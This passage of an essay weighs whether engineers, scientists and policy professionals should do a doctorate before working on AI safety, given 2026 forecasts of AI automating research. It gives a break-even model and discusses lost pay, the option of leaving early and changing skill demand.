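The 40-year-old engineer might get more from each year of a doctorate than a new graduate would. Gleave suggests that some future research leads should first spend a year or two as contributors, because companies often teach engineering faster than universities. They can then start the doctorate with more independence and skip the stage in which junior students mainly help senior ones. A senior engineer may already have much of this experience, if their skills carry over to machine learning. They could test that by trying to reproduce a published paper. Google DeepMind's safety team has said it would probably want to interview a prospective research engineer who can reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours.

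An engineer who passes this test mainly lacks research taste, and should compare a doctorate with any job offer by how often an experienced researcher would criticise the engineer's own ideas. A contributor post where staff regularly propose projects could provide that criticism on a full salary. The case for a doctorate is stronger if every available job involves carrying out a fixed agenda. Gleave warns that moving from an industry salary to a stipend feels like a massive pay cut, and suggests keeping to a strict budget beforehand, which is easier for a young engineer than for one with two children.

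The 35-year-old scientist, who can already do research independently, has much less to gain. The scientist lacks judgement about which machine-learning projects are promising and which results matter for safety. A second doctorate could help with choosing projects, but by Gleave's own account it would do little to teach which results matter for safety.

*So you want to work on technical AI safety* gives an example of a shorter route. After a PhD in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, its author worked as a software engineer at start-ups for a couple of years and then did a fellowship. The author now leads research on language models at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation. They would count among the research leads with PhDs, but did not need a second PhD, in machine learning.

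The 45-year-old policy professional already has a record that government employers understand. A doctorate would make most sense if they wanted a post that requires one, such as a professorship in law or public policy. They are more likely to need a working knowledge of AI to advise officials on it, and they can get that without learning to lead technical research.

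## What five years cost if AI advances quickly

Someone who applies to American doctoral programmes in December 2026 would start in autumn 2027 and finish around 2032. OpenAI said in September that it was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when that student would still be in the first year. How much someone gives up by spending five years on a PhD therefore depends partly on their timelines, meaning their probabilities for when AI will be able to do most research or other work that people do.

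### How close AI is to doing research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that these increases may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers give to agents, as well as greater ability. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

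These tasks take a person a working day at most, whereas a doctoral project takes months. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested something closer to real research. Recent models had to discover a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. The test covers only one technique, but it suggests that AI was still much worse at finding new ideas this autumn than at carrying out short tasks.

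Google DeepMind was more cautious than OpenAI in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was taking over some parts of the work with humans still involved. By late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). It is hard to tell whether the situation had changed in a few weeks or he was using a looser standard. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are becoming harder to measure.

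Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on entirely than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. They published in a hurry and accept that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt these would change the conclusion.

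OpenAI's own researchers value AI highly, but not yet nearly as much as their whole team. EconoTimes reports that, in answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents.

The forecasts have changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the three forecasters' timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November his median had moved at least another year earlier. These forecasts change too much to base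 a five-year plan on, but each change was towards an earlier date.

Other published estimates give a slow outcome a higher probability. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed several in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in May 2026. Forecasters he trusts gave about a 10% chance that AI would begin automating AI research in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that this happens by the end of 2028, which leaves 40% for later dates or never. Todd plans for three scenarios, ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades.

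### The argument that timelines matter little

In early 2023 Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued that people should give timelines much less weight than their fit for a particular doctorate. His post, *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023), begins by explaining that people often mistake the median of a forecast for the date when something will happen.

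Lawsen used a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would arrive. It came from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The median date was July 2027, but the forecasters gave AGI only a 7% chance of arriving in 2027 and an 11% chance of not arriving before 2050. They gave a 41% chance to dates after January 2029, which was six years away, and a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived. Leaving out that 9%, the chance that AGI would take more than six years was 41/91, or 45%. If all work after AGI is worthless, someone who delayed their career by six years would keep 45% of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made their later work more than 2.2 times as valuable.

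That forecast is now old, and an applicant today would have to repeat the calculation with current numbers. Even at the time, Lawsen thought such predictions were so unreliable that people should spread their probabilities over a wider range of dates, both earlier and later.

Lawsen also thought that calling a doctorate a delay exaggerates the time lost. A doctoral student is more like a junior researcher than a pupil, at least once classes are over. He pointed to the safety researcher Collin Burns, who had produced a notable paper by the second year of his PhD. People who skip the doctorate also spend their first years learning. 80,000 Hours repeats Lawsen's conclusion in its guide to technical research and adds that the differences between the jobs and doctorates open to someone usually matter more than the delay.

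Lawsen made some exceptions. If AGI is close, it will probably come from scaling up today's best models, which are harder to study at a university. Very short timelines also make it less sensible to do a doctorate on an unrelated topic just to build skills. He also said it looks like a mistake to do a doctorate before checking whether one can enter the field directly. That applies especially to the 40-year-old engineer, who can find out by applying for a few months.

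### Why early work might be worth more

One commenter objected that Lawsen's calculation treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens. The commenter guessed that the AI safety community was growing by more than 40% a year and might still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger was greatest. As a field grows, each person's contribution becomes a smaller share of the whole, so a year spent building up the field would be worth 10–20% more if it came a year earlier. The commenter estimated that over a decade this could make a year of work now worth three to ten times as much as one later. Growth of 10–20% a year compounds to a factor of 2.6 to 6.2 over a decade, so the top of the commenter's range requires faster growth for at least part of that time.

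The field still seems to be growing quickly. EconoTimes reports that the staff effort OpenAI classifies as safety and alignment work rose by 77% between January and September 2026. That is one company's rough measure, and part of the rise was a response to a security incident in July.

The commenter also objected that a hundred people working for one year cannot achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten, because later experiments often depend on what earlier ones found. People may have more influence if AGI comes soon, since fewer others will have had time to work on the problem. Someone who thinks short, medium and long timelines are equally likely might then do best to put about 70% of their effort into the short ones.

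Lawsen accepted that growth matters but gave reasons why later work might be worth more. Researchers who work shortly before AGI will know much better what it looks like. Research leads may become more useful as more junior people who need direction join the field. He also argued that a doctorate removes the most junior years of a career rather than delaying the whole career. This argument is good for a 22-year-old but weaker for a senior engineer, who might do useful work within months of being hired.

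Lawsen and the commenter disagreed less than it seems. The commenter thought that moving the median forecast for AGI from 25 years away to 20 would make little difference, but that the probability of AGI within ten years could matter a great deal. In 2026 many forecasters are arguing about whether AGI is one year away or five, so the commenter's warning about the near term is more relevant now than when Lawsen wrote.

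Todd's advice in May was accordingly more urgent. He told Qureshi that people can often move into AI risk work in a couple of months, even without a background in AI. He does not think everyone has to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior government official have very different opportunities to help now. A new graduate gives up relatively little by training for longer, but the 45-year-old policy professional would give up much more, because they could use twenty years of experience immediately.

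### How much better the later work must be

The calculation below is an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions rather than forecasts. Let *s* be the share of a person's expected research years that remain after the doctorate, and *p* the value of a year of doctoral research relative to a year of direct work. Someone who starts work immediately gets the full value of their research years, which we can set at 1. Someone who does a doctorate gets *p*(1 − *s*) while studying. After that they get *s*, multiplied by however much the doctorate has improved their work. The two totals are equal when that improvement is

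(1 − *p*(1 − *s*)) / *s*

This is the break-even multiplier, or how many times more valuable the person's later work must become to justify the time spent on the doctorate. Suppose the chance that human research still matters halves every *H* years. After a five-year doctorate, *s* = 2^(−5/*H*).

| Years for the chance to halve (*H*) | Multiplier if doctoral research has no value (*p* = 0) | Multiplier if it is half as valuable as direct work (*p* = 0.5) |
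|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

A few researchers contribute far more than most, so a doctorate that turned a contributor into a successful research lead could plausibly double or triple the value of their work. A second doctorate is much less likely to do that for the 35-year-old scientist. The choice of topic also matters, because when *H* is 3 in the table, useful doctoral research reduces the required improvement from 3.2 times to 2.1 times.

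Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research by the end of 2028. If human research stops mattering at that point, *H* is about 2. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues would imply an *H* of 1 or less. At *H* = 1, the multiplier is 32 if research during the doctorate has no value, and 16.5 if it has half the value of direct work. No training could plausibly make someone's later work that much more valuable.

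But human research may keep some value after that point. A company that would choose AI researchers over human ones if it had to pick might still get better results from using both. People may also have to check safety work done by AI systems they do not fully trust. Whether a doctorate is still worth doing on short timelines depends mainly on how much of this work remains and for how long, which none of these forecasts settles.

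Someone unsure about timelines might give equal chances to a fast world, where *H* is 1, and a slow world, where *H* is 10. With *p* = 0, their multiplier is about 1.55, close to the figure for the slow world alone, because most of their expected research years are in the slow world. This is the strongest point in Lawsen's favour. However, if a year of work were worth ten times as much in the fast world, the multiplier would rise to 2.7. So even someone who thinks a slow outcome is quite likely can have good reason to start work now.

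Age makes less difference than timelines. When *H* is 10 and *p* is 0, the required multiplier is 1.45 for someone with 40 working years left and 1.55 for someone with 25. Reducing *H* to 5 raises it to about 2 for both. Extra preparation also makes more difference than age. If the engineer first spends two years as a research assistant, and those years also produce nothing of value, the seven years require a multiplier of about 2.6 at *H* = 5.

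The model leaves out the growth of the field. If work is worth 10% more for each year earlier it happens, the multiplier for *H* = 10 and *p* = 0 rises from 1.4 to 2.3, and at 20% it rises to 3.5. The model also assumes that the person can get a research job immediately, which is doubtful because fellowships and employers reject so many applicants. Someone who would otherwise spend a year applying unsuccessfully gives up less by studying. Finally, the model doesn't cover jobs that require a PhD, such as professorships, because skipping the degree doesn't let someone start those jobs sooner.

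### Lost pay and leaving early

The best available pay figures are out of date. The median Bay Area software salary in 2020 exceeded a typical American doctoral stipend in 2022 by $192,000 a year, or $960,000 over five years before tax. The gap may be larger for people who could work at a leading AI company, since 80,000 Hours says AI jobs often pay more than other technology jobs. It is smaller for engineers outside the Bay Area and for most scientists and civil servants. Applicants can get a better estimate by comparing the stipend they are offered with the pay of a job they could get.

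The lost pay could also have done some good if donated. An engineer who stayed in software on the median Bay Area salary could fund someone else's doctorate by donating about 27% of that salary.

Counting on earning the money back after 2032 would be risky. Todd described to Qureshi a model from the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold even after full AGI, then crash some years later. Todd considers the long-term outlook for pay very uncertain. Even if wages don't fall, an older student has fewer years to rebuild savings, so age matters more for household finances than for the break-even multiplier.

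One commenter on Lawsen's post had avoided a doctorate, largely because of the pay, and become an independent researcher. They still thought this was worth it because they could learn only the skills that mattered for alignment. But they found it harder to learn rigorous methods and publish papers, and worried that their lack of prestige would hinder some plans.

A student can limit the loss by leaving early. 80,000 Hours says it is relatively easy to drop out if someone learns that there is less time than they thought, and Lawsen notes that it is easier to leave a doctorate than to start one. If *H* is 5, a student who leaves after two years loses about 24% of their expected research years, compared with 50% for one who stays all five.

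The option to leave a PhD early offers limited protection. Lawsen himself points out that if timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, it is too late to switch. American programmes also put most of their classes at the beginning, so a student who leaves after two years may have had little practice in choosing research questions, which was the main reason to enrol. A switcher may also have sold a house, moved a family and left a senior job that is no longer available. Deciding in advance what evidence would be enough to leave, and keeping in touch with possible employers, would help.

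### How automation changes the skills in demand

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. They expected research taste, strategic judgement, working with people and directing AI systems to matter more. Most employers of technical researchers still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but a majority thought that people who create entirely new lines of research would become more valuable within two years.

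Experienced engineers already get more out of AI tools than junior ones, according to MATS. They notice when the AI's code is badly designed and correct it, whereas junior engineers often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. This favours a 40-year-old engineer, whose judgement about software is becoming more useful, over a lawyer who plans to learn programming and start as a junior contributor.

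These expectations support the main argument for a doctorate, that it develops research taste. The results from Owen and Bye also fit, since AI did poorly at finding new methods. But two to five years from late 2025 means late 2027 to late 2030, and a student who starts in autumn 2027 would spend all of that time at university. By the time they finish in 2032, AI may be better at choosing research questions too. The forecast therefore favours people who already have good taste, or can develop it in a job, more clearly than people about to begin five years of training.

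The employers' predictions could also be wrong. A reader asked how well MATS's similar report from 2024 had held up, and its author replied that nobody had formally checked, but that the broad types of role still seemed sound. The author said companies still wanted people who run experiments, but increasingly wanted them to have excellent research taste too.

Governance work may change more slowly, because much of it is persuading and negotiating with people. MATS reported growing demand for staff who can manage projects across organisations and turn technical findings into policy. The 45-year-old policy professional may therefore have more years of useful work ahead than a technical researcher. But a doctorate would take them away from that work during years when governments may make their most important decisions about AI.
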